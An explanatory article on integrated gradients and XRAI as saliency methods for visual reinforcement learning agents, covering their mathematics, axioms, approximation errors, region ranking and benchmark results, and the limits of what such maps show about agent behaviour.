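# Integrated gradients and XRAI for explaining visual reinforcement learning policies: how they work, where they fail and how to test them

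## What is a pixel attribution for a visual policy?

A pixel attribution gives each pixel of an input image a score for its contribution to one chosen output of a neural network. The scores form a saliency map when laid over the image as colours. Most attribution methods started out on image classifiers, networks that take in a photograph and return a label such as "dog". Two of these methods are integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, and XRAI, which turns pixel scores into scores for whole regions. Both need only an image as input, a number as output and a gradient connecting the two, so they can also be applied to a network that plays a video game or steers a car from camera frames. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists integrated gradients among the ways to find the important features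 in such an agent's observations.

### From frames to actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step, collects rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Its policy is the function that maps each observation to a choice of action. In a visual policy, that function is a neural network and the observation is made of pixels.

Many of the agents that researchers have examined with saliency maps descend from a design in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. Atari 2600 games produce colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square around the playing area, then stacked the last four squares into a single input. One frame of Pong, a two-paddle tennis game, shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. With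 several recent frames, the network can infer approximate velocity, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

The network therefore receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers at each step, and an attribution has to score each one. A single map drawn over one frame either merges or drops the scores for the other three. Some agents instead take one frame at a time and store information about earlier frames in an internal memory. A map over the current frame then leaves out the memory's contribution.

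The stack goes into a convolutional network. In the 2013 design, the first layer slides 16 small filters, each 8 by 8 pixels, across the input, and each filter responds wherever its pattern of light and dark appears. The second layer applies filters to the first layer's responses. A further 256 units then combine the results from across the frame, and the last layer outputs one number for each action the game allows.

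The meaning of those last numbers depends on the kind of agent. In a deep Q-network, the kind Mnih and colleagues built, each number is a Q-value, an estimate of the return the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The return is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Except when it explores at random, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

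The actor in an actor-critic network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each action, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The critic outputs a single number, the state value, which estimates the return from the current state if the agent keeps following its policy. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which the actor and critic share every layer except the last.

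For a game with six actions, a Q-network outputs six numbers that could be explained, and an actor-critic network outputs six logits (or probabilities) and a state value. The number the investigator chooses to explain is the attribution target, and the choice can change the map considerably. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) gives an early example for a policy. Its network played the driving game Enduro and computed the state value separately from the advantage of each action, which is how much better that action is than the policy's average. The map for the state value highlighted the score display and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The map for the advantage stayed mostly dark until a car was directly in front. An ordinary Q-network doesn't separate the two quantities. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based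 Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out that each of its outputs encodes both the value of the situation and the value of the action.

### From a gradient to a coloured map

Take a network so small that it has two pixels and one output, the logit for moving a paddle up:

logit = 3 × A − 0.5 × B + 1

A and B are the brightnesses of the two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The gradient of the logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel brightens, here 3 for A and −0.5 for B. Brightening A by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.3, while brightening B by the same amount lowers it by 0.05. By this measure, A matters six times as much as B.

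Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear case like this one and extended the idea to deep image classifiers. A deep network is not linear, so its gradients differ from image to image. Near any one image, though, a linear function approximates the network well, and the weights of that function are the gradients at that image. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients during training, computes them all in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues then took absolute values and, for colour images, kept only the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. In the toy network this leaves 3 and 0.5, which no longer show that B counts against moving up.

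The last step is to draw the scores as an image. Wang and colleagues put the grey game frame into the green and blue channels of a colour picture and the sizes of the gradients into the red channel, which tinted pixels with large gradients red. The colours have no units. If the plotting software also scales the scores so that the largest gets full colour, a network that barely responds to the frame produces as vivid a map as one that responds strongly.

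A pixel's gradient also differs from its contribution to the logit. Suppose pixel A is black. Its gradient is still 3, but at brightness 0 it adds nothing to the logit. With A at 0.2 and B at 0.9, the two pixels add 0.6 and −0.45, which are much closer in size than their gradients, 3 and −0.5. A contribution is defined only relative to another image, here an all-black one, and integrated gradients is one way to make that comparison for a nonlinear network.

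### Two families of methods

Gradient-based methods use the network's derivatives, as described above. Perturbation methods instead blur or mask part of the frame, run the network again and measure how much the output changes.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, built the best-known perturbation method for policies because they found the gradient maps of the time hard to read. To score one location, they blended a blurred copy of the frame into the original through a soft round mask centred on that spot, so that a ball there would smear into its surroundings. They fed both frames to an actor-critic network and computed ½‖z − z′‖², half the squared distance between the logits z for the original frame and z′ for the blurred one. A large score means that blurring that spot changed the logits a lot. The score doesn't show which action gained,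 because it combines the changes in all the logits. They scored the effect on the state value in the same way, and drew the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red.

Scoring every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame by perturbation takes about 256 extra runs of the network, while a plain gradient map takes one backward pass. Integrated gradients is also a gradient method, but its compute falls between the two because it needs gradients at many points along its path. This extra compute matters to people who need attributions continually. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which feeds attributions back into the training of a visual policy, uses a related method called DeepLIFT and notes that integrated gradients needs more compute because of its path.

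Gradient and masking methods both produce scores that partly reflect how the network responds to images it never met in training. A gradient points towards the tiny change that would move the output most. Greydanus and colleagues objected that such a change often has no physical meaning, because real game frames don't differ from one another in that way. Masking with a grey square adds edges and a colour to the image, which in their example might make a classifier more confident that it shows an elephant. Blurring is gentler, but it still produces frames that no Atari game draws, such as one with a blurred ball.

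*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), whose literature search ended with 2024, counts 32 works that explain an agent's actions with saliency maps. Fifteen use attention modules, which are extra parts of the network that weight regions of the image and normally have to be in place before training. Ten use perturbations and seven use gradients. The small number of gradient works helps explain why most of the evidence on gradient methods still comes from classifiers.

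### What people want from a map

Attribution maps can help debug a policy. Greydanus and colleagues had agents that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the maps for these agents highlighted the corridors of the maze but not the ghosts. This led them to re-examine the reward, and they noticed that an agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

The other main use is to find out whether an agent that plays well relies on the object its designers intended or on something that merely correlates with it. Greydanus and colleagues created such a case by training networks to imitate an expert player and encoding the expert's choice of move in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the frame. Nobody could tell these agents from control agents with random hint pixels by their play alone, but the maps showed a clear difference.

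*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports a case that was not set up deliberately. An agent played Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the character runs from left to right, and the attribution map highlighted the timer in the corner and the clouds in the background. Both change steadily as the character advances, so both correlate with reward. The map only suggested that the agent relied on such features, and the stronger evidence came from two experiments. Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it reached the same training reward. They also blacked out the scoreboard during normal training, and the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40.

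### Three claims that a map may support

People use the same saliency map to support quite different claims. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes the usual chain of inference for game-playing agents, which goes from salient concepts to a learned representation, and from that representation to behaviour. Its example is Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores quickly once the ball breaks through to the space behind. The map highlights the bricks, so the agent is assumed to have learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel and to move so as to send the ball there. Each step of this inference can fail separately. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps of agents, and only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

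The most modest claim, the sensitivity claim, is that changing these pixels on this frame would change the chosen output. A raw gradient map supports this by construction, provided the changes are very small. For larger changes, or for a method that processes the gradients further, the claim needs a fidelity test, which alters the highly ranked pixels and measures the effect on the output.

The learning claim is the stronger claim that the map reflects something the network learned in training, such as a representation of the ball. Everyday phrasing makes it easy to confuse sensitivity with learning. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which suggests recognition, although the gradient only measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in that pixel. A ball is small and bright with sharp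 edges, so a method that favours bright, sharp-edged objects will outline it whatever the network has learned. The natural check is to replace the trained weights with random ones and see whether the map changes.

The behaviour claim is about what the agent would do if the scene were different. It is usually the claim that matters to whoever decides whether to use the agent, and it is the hardest for a map to support. Unlike a classifier's label, an agent's action helps determine the next frame, so a small difference in one output can grow over hundreds of steps or vanish by the next one.

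An attribution map can look plausible and still lead to a wrong prediction of an agent's behaviour. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained Pong agents that scored well and whose maps suggested sensible reasons for their moves. When they made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, the agent could no longer even catch the ball, a failure that had not been clear from the maps. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so its paddle's position is nearly as good a guide as the ball itself, and an agent can learn to rely on the paddle instead.

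Maps do sometimes predict behaviour correctly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds up saliency scores by object in Breakout, mainly using a method that passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer. The bricks received about 60% of the total for two kinds of Q-network and about 20% for two kinds of actor-critic agent. When the bricks changed colour, the Q-networks lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the actor-critic agents lost almost none. The wall and score display had low saliency scores, and recolouring the wall or altering the display had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

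## How do integrated gradients work?

### When the gradient is zero

A gradient can be zero for a feature that the output clearly depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-input example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network with a single input feature x computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, the rectified linear unit used in most image networks, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2 and the baseline, the reference that stands for absent information, is 0, the output rises by 1 between them. The whole rise must be due to x because there is no other feature. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function is flat there, an effect known as saturation, so a gradient map would leave x blank.

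The gradient does register the rise at points closer to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed moving from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averaging the gradient over all the points on the way, and multiplying by the distance the feature has moved. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the integrated gradient of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

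where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the baseline is a black image, the points on the line are copies of the frame at increasing brightness.

In the example, the point at fraction α is 2α. The gradient there is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2 − 0, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

For a linear network, the averaging makes no difference, because the gradients are the same everywhere. With a black baseline, pixels A and B in the two-pixel network get the same attributions as before, 0.6 and −0.45.

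### From an integral to a sum

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With five steps, the saturation example has points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the sum gives 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 51 steps, 25 points lie below 1, so the sum gives 2 × 25/51, or about 0.98. Adding steps can also make the result worse. Six steps give only 0.67, because one of the points lands exactly on the corner at x = 1, where software usually takes the gradient of ReLU to be 0.

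Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. The exact attributions add up to a network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, so they recommended checking that the approximate attributions nearly do too, and increasing the number of steps if they don't.

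Attributions can pass that check and still be inaccurate for individual pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to compute integrated gradients exactly for networks built from ReLU and similar layers. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the line from baseline to image divides into segments where the gradient is constant, and adding up the segments' contributions gives the exact integral. The paper compares exact and approximate scores for three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With just enough steps for the attributions to add up, the approximate scores differed from the exact ones by an average of 25%, 24% and 45%. This is probably because errors of opposite sign on different pixels cancel in the total, which is all the check measures.

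The three classifiers needed an average of 137, 150 and 269 steps to get reliably within 5% of the exact scores, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. These averages are for a sum that includes the baseline and omits the input. The trapezoidal rule, which includes both ends at half weight, needed 92, 92 and 223 steps, but it did worse than the simpler sum on some images. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found cases where five steps happened to come very close to the exact scores while four or six were far off, much as in the saturation example.

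The points can also be spaced unequally. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error, in which each interval contributes half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the interval's width. It therefore places points closer together where the gradient changes fast. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the network, building a graph classifier that uses polynomials in place of ReLU. A few well-chosen points then give the exact integral. A network with three nonlinear blocks, for example, needs four. This doesn't help with a policy already trained with ReLU.

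All of these measurements come from classifiers, and a policy could need a different number of steps. The exact method covers Atari networks made of convolutional, fully connected and ReLU layers, as long as the attribution target is a logit, a Q-value or the state value. An investigator can therefore compute exact scores for a sample of frames and use them to choose the number of steps. At 150 steps a frame, 1,000 frames take 150,000 forward and 150,000 backward passes.

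### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms, properties that any sensible attribution should have, because they didn't trust the available experiments. If someone alters the highest-scoring pixels and the output drops, the attribution map may be right, or the output may have dropped because the altered image is unlike the training images.

*Sensitivity (a)* requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this requirement, as in the saturation example. *Sensitivity (b)*, also known as the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for any feature the output doesn't depend on, such as a pixel that preprocessing crops away before the frame reaches the network.

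*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks which give the same output for every input also get the same attributions, however differently they are built. Sundararajan and colleagues compared these two:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function, which is 0 when x₁ is below 1. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the layers by their own rules, give different scores for the two networks. Integrated gradients always gives the same scores for networks that compute the same function, because it uses only gradients and equal functions have equal gradients.

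*Linearity* requires that if one output is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For a policy, the attribution map for the difference between two action logits therefore equals the difference between the two logits' maps.

*Symmetry preservation* applies to features whose values can be swapped without ever changing the output. If two such features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores.

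The check on the number of steps relies on *completeness*, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the target's value for the input and its value for the baseline. Completeness also means that the scores have the same units as the target. When the target is a logit, a feature with a score of 0.6 contributes 0.6 logit units to that difference.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the network's output at fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Integrating the sum term by term gives each feature's integrated gradient, so the integrated gradients add up to that difference.

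The corners in ReLU networks complicate this proof. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this isn't enough. They proved completeness for functions whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate and whose gradient exists at almost every point on the line itself. Common networks mostly meet these stronger conditions. The function max(x₁, x₂) fails the second condition when the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal everywhere on that line and neither partial derivative exists there.

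Completeness also allows large scores of opposite sign to cancel, because it fixes only the signed sum of the scores. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) trained a small classifier on points with two coordinates. Some points got a large positive score for one coordinate and a large negative score for the other, although the network's output for them was almost the same as for their neighbours. To rule out such cancellation, they proposed a further axiom requiring the absolute values of the scores to add up to the absolute change in output.

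That goes too far as a general requirement. In the two-pixel linear network, A raises the logit by 0.6 and B lowers it by 0.45, so the absolute values sum to 1.05 while the logit changes by only 0.15. Those scores are correct, since the two pixels do have opposite effects. Cancellation is worth looking for, but it isn't always an error.

### Why a path, and why a straight one?

Integrated gradients is one of a family of path methods, which follow a path from the baseline to the input and credit each feature with the change in output due to its movement along the path. The choice of path affects the scores whenever features interact. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x₁ × x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The path divides the unit square into two areas, with the area below it equal to the score of x₁ and the area above it equal to the score of x₂. The scores always add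 up to 1, as completeness requires, but any split is possible. A straight line gives each feature ½, while a path that raises x₁ from 0 to 1 before changing x₂ gives all the credit to x₂.

Sundararajan and colleagues began their argument for integrated gradients by claiming that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They relied on a theorem from economics about cost sharing, which means dividing the cost of a joint project among participants according to their demands. Integrated gradients has the same formula as a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.

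"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" then claims that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. If x₁ runs ahead of x₂ for part of a path, one can construct a symmetric function that acts like a product during that stretch and is constant outside it. As with x₁ × x₂, the lagging feature gets more of the credit, although the two are interchangeable.

Sundararajan and colleagues noted an exception to this argument. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over several paths, satisfies the same axioms. It switches features from their baseline value to their input value one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages these changes over every possible order. For some functions, its scores differ from those of integrated gradients.

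Integrated gradients and the Shapley-Shubik method can give different answers for the same function, such as F = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, x₂ is always three times x₁, so the minimum is x₁. The gradient is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley-Shubik method switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages over the possible orders. The first switch changes nothing because the other feature is still 0, and the second raises the output to 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

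The Shapley-Shubik method's drawbacks are mostly practical. An image's pixels can be switched from baseline to frame in far too many orders to evaluate them all, and switching them one by one produces mixtures of frame and baseline unlike any training image.

### Corrections to the uniqueness claim

Both stages of the argument have gaps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. The cost-sharing theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when a pixel brightens, and attributions can be negative, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks.

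Without those assumptions, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, and some of them give odd results. For example, with F = x₁ × x₂ and an input of (0.5, 1), a path can go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), then back to (0.5, 1). This path gives x₁ a score of −0.5 and x₂ a score of 1. The scores add up correctly to 0.5, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

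Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly those that average attributions over paths that never double back. These include the Shapley-Shubik method as well as integrated gradients.

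The symmetry argument has a narrower gap. Lerma and Lucas noticed that symmetry preservation applies only to features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others without breaking the axiom. They called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines because of it.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) then proved four corrected versions, each with a set of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. One stays close to the original argument. It covers methods that follow a single path without doubling back, and it requires that they preserve symmetry and that their scores not depend on units, so that measuring brightness from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1 gives the same map. The units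 requirement forces the path to have the same shape for every image, stretched to fit, and symmetry then makes that shape a straight line.

The other three don't assume a path at all. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that each characterisation fixes the path in advance, but that is not true of these. Each includes an axiom that one could reasonably dispute:

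- Proportionality states that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, credit must be proportional to their values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for inputs to a network.
- Symmetric monotonicity compares two features, possibly of different networks. If the output responds at least as strongly to one as to the other at every point, its score per unit of change must be at least as large.
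- The last version starts from products of powers and extends to smooth functions by approximation. For x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, with both features raised from 0 to 2, it gives x₁ a share of 100/101 because x₁ appears 100 times in the product. The Shapley-Shubik method gives each feature half.

So integrated gradients is the only method for anyone who accepts one of these sets of axioms, but which set to accept depends on the use. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. The theorems also take the baseline as given, so they don't help with choosing it. Sarpong and Commey show that for x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) shifts all the credit to x₂.

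### Scores and removals

Integrated gradients can satisfy every axiom and still give a large score to a pixel whose removal would not change the agent's action, even though people often read a large score as a sign that it would. In a two-pixel version of the saturation example, the output is x₁ + x₂ until it reaches 1, where it stops rising. With a black baseline and both pixels at 1, integrated gradients gives each pixel a score of ½. Blackening either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough by itself.

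The min example has the opposite problem, because x₂ scores zero even though setting it to its baseline value lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sensitivity (a) doesn't apply in either case, since it covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in a single feature. Sarpong and Commey accordingly distinguish attribution from the effect of an intervention, and say that confusing the two is a major source of misinterpretation.

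A policy's output can also change without changing the action. Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest logit, and the logits are 2.0 for "up" and 0.5 for the next best action. Even if blackening a pixel with a score of 0.6 lowers the logit for "up" by the full 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, "up" is still ahead by 0.9, and the agent makes the same move.

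## How does XRAI turn pixel scores into regions?

A single pixel's integrated gradient can mislead even when the scores for the whole image add up correctly. XRAI (eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals) pools the pixel scores over patches of the image and ranks the patches. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *XRAI* and tested it on photograph classifiers.

### Two pixels and one peak

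Kapishnikov and colleagues started from a check called Perturbation-ε. It sets one feature to zero, leaves the others alone and records the change in output, Δy. To pass, the feature's score must be at least ε × Δy, for some chosen ε between 0 and 1. If ε is tiny, a feature whose removal changes the output needs only a small score to pass.

They ran the check on made-up images of two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. They laid a 20 by 20 grid over the possible brightness pairs, set the output to 1 at (127, 127) and to a random number between 0 and 0.5 at the other grid points, and interpolated a smooth surface. The surface has one peak among random low hills. Changing either pixel's brightness from 127 makes the output drop sharply, so both pixels matter equally near the peak.

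Plain gradients fail the check because the network's output is flat at its peak. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the line from the baseline to the image, so the way the output rises and falls along that line determines how the two pixels share the credit. In some runs, one pixel's gradients cancelled out, leaving it with a score of zero while the other pixel got all the credit. Kapishnikov and colleagues objected that two networks could agree about the image but differ far away from it merely because training started from different weights. They argued that such differences should not affect a good attribution.

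The sum of the two scores stayed reliable because completeness fixes it, however the model's output rises and falls between the baseline and the input. Kapishnikov and colleagues concluded that scores summed over a region are more reliable than scores for single pixels.

The example supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because its region is the entire image, and completeness fixes the sum only for the entire image. In one patch of a real photograph, the sum can still depend on what happens along the path. The paper's real example is a photograph of a cat and a dog. The scores for "cat" had both signs all over the picture, but their sum was positive inside the cat's bounding box and negative inside the dog's. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so evidence for "dog" lowers the probability of "cat". The photograph makes the idea plausible, but it is a single case.

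### Segments, scores and a greedy search

XRAI first divides the image into segments without using the network. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's segmentation method starts from single pixels and merges neighbouring patches when the colour difference across their border is small compared with the differences inside them. A scale parameter influences segment size, but the size and number of segments also vary greatly with local contrast, according to *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms* in the documentation for scikit-image, the image-processing library that Kapishnikov and colleagues used.

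XRAI runs the segmentation at six scales (50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200) and keeps the segments from all of them, so that it doesn't depend on one setting. Each run covers the whole image, so the segments overlap heavily. A dog's eye might be one segment at a small scale and part of a segment covering the whole head at a larger one. XRAI drops segments of fewer than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels. Segment borders tend to follow edges in the image, and the pixels on either side of a thin edge often have related scores, so XRAI widens the segments to include both sides. These settings suit photographs, but 5 pixels is a much larger share of an 84 by 84 game frame.

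XRAI then scores the pixels by computing integrated gradients from a black baseline and again from a white one, because a black baseline gives dark pixels little or no credit. A pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to the full brightness range, so no pixel gets a lower score merely for being dark or bright. Random baselines would also spread the credit, but the map would change from run to run. XRAI can also use other pixel attributions in place of integrated gradients. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) did this to compare several attribution methods region by region.

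The last stage is a greedy search. XRAI starts with an empty mask, computes a gain for every unused segment, adds the segment with the highest gain and repeats until the mask covers the image or no segments remain. The order in which XRAI adds segments ranks them, so a viewer can display only the top-ranked segments, up to any fraction of the image. In a photograph with two goldfinches, the top 3% of the area showed one bird and the top 10% showed both.

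The gain is the attribution per pixel, counting only pixels that the mask doesn't already cover:

gain(s) = (sum of scores over pixels in s but not in M) / (number of pixels in s but not in M)

Here s is a segment and M is the mask so far. The paper's printed algorithm subtracts the mask, as in the formula above, but the published results used a variant described in a footnote, which takes the average over the union of the mask and the segment. According to the footnote, subtraction can give better results.

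The two variants can rank the same segments differently. Suppose segment C contains segment A, while B and D are separate from both and from each other:

| Segment | Pixels | Sum of scores | Gain at the start | Gain after A, by subtraction | Gain after A, by union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.30 | 0.00300 | (chosen) | (chosen) |
| C | 250 | 0.48 | 0.00192 | 0.00120 | 0.00192 |
| B | 400 | 0.60 | 0.00150 | 0.00150 | 0.00180 |
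| D | 25 | 0.01 | 0.00040 | 0.00040 | 0.00248 |

Both variants select A first. C initially has the second-highest gain, but much of its score comes from pixels it shares with A. C's other 150 pixels sum to only 0.18, a gain of 0.0012 per pixel, so B ranks above C in the variant that subtracts A's pixels.

The union variant adds D second, although D's pixels have the lowest scores. Adding any of the three segments lowers the mask's average, and D lowers it least because it is so small. C follows, then B. The union variant can therefore favour segments because they are small, so anyone comparing a new result with the 2019 figures needs to know which variant produced the new result.

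Pooling also discards information, because positive and negative scores cancel inside a segment. This helps remove noise but can also hide real effects. In the two-pixel linear network, a segment containing both pixels would hide their opposite effects. Segments with negative totals enter the mask last, after neutral background. If an obstacle counts against moving up, it should rank last for "up", and someone who looks only at the top-ranked 20% of the frame will miss it.

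### Running it

The open-source *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a research group at Google, includes XRAI. Users write the function that passes the network's gradients to the library, so the target can be a Q-value as easily as a class score. Google Cloud still offered XRAI as of May 2026, with an optional blurred baseline and 1 to 100 integration steps. That maximum is lower than the average step counts Sotoudeh and Thakur found for a simple sum, but XRAI may work with fewer steps because some pixel errors cancel within a segment.

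Speed is a bigger obstacle for anyone with many frames to explain. In *SWAG* (2021), Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues timed XRAI at about 31 seconds per 224 by 224 photograph on one graphics card. At that rate, 1,000 frames would take more than eight hours, although smaller frames should go faster. Grad-CAM took 0.03 seconds per photograph. This popular method weights the responses of a late convolutional layer by their gradients and stretches the coarse result over the image.

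### The 2019 benchmark

Kapishnikov and colleagues also devised performance information curves, a way to score maps. The method starts from a completely blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the order that the map ranks them. The classifier then processes each partly restored image, which resembles a photograph with a blurred background.

The horizontal axis of the curve is the information in the restored image, estimated as its compressed file size divided by that of the original. On the vertical axis, the accuracy information curve plots the share of images that the classifier gets right at each information level. The softmax information curve instead plots the probability of the original label divided by its probability for the untouched image. A larger area under either curve means that the map ranked useful pixels higher.

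These are the areas for two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Ranking | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated gradients, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
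| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM score almost the same. Grad-CAM is ahead on one of the four measures, and XRAI's lead on two of the others is 0.003 or less. The gap between XRAI and integrated gradients with the same two baselines is much larger, at 0.093 to 0.174. Both use the same kind of pixel scores, so that gap must come from grouping them into regions. With a black baseline alone, integrated gradients did worse on one measure than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

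XRAI had a clearer lead on a second test, which compares maps with outlines of the objects in ImageNet photographs. Its area under the curve was 0.836, against 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for integrated gradients with black and white baselines. XRAI has an advantage on this test because its segments follow the edges of objects.

### A preference for connected regions

Measuring compressed size instead of area favours connected regions, which is partly why Kapishnikov and colleagues chose it. A thousand sharp pixels scattered over a blurred photograph usually take more bytes to store than a thousand in one patch, so a grainy map reaches a given information level with fewer pixels restored. They argued that counting pixels would be unfair in the other direction, because a few pixels along edges can convey more than the same number in a smooth area, just as a sketch of a cat is easier to recognise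 than a small patch of fur.

That is a fair point about information, but they also argued that people find cluttered pictures harder to take in. How easy a map is to read doesn't affect whether it describes the network correctly. They also defended the curves on the grounds that the resulting rankings agreed with visual impressions and with the localisation scores, both of which tend to favour neat, object-shaped regions.

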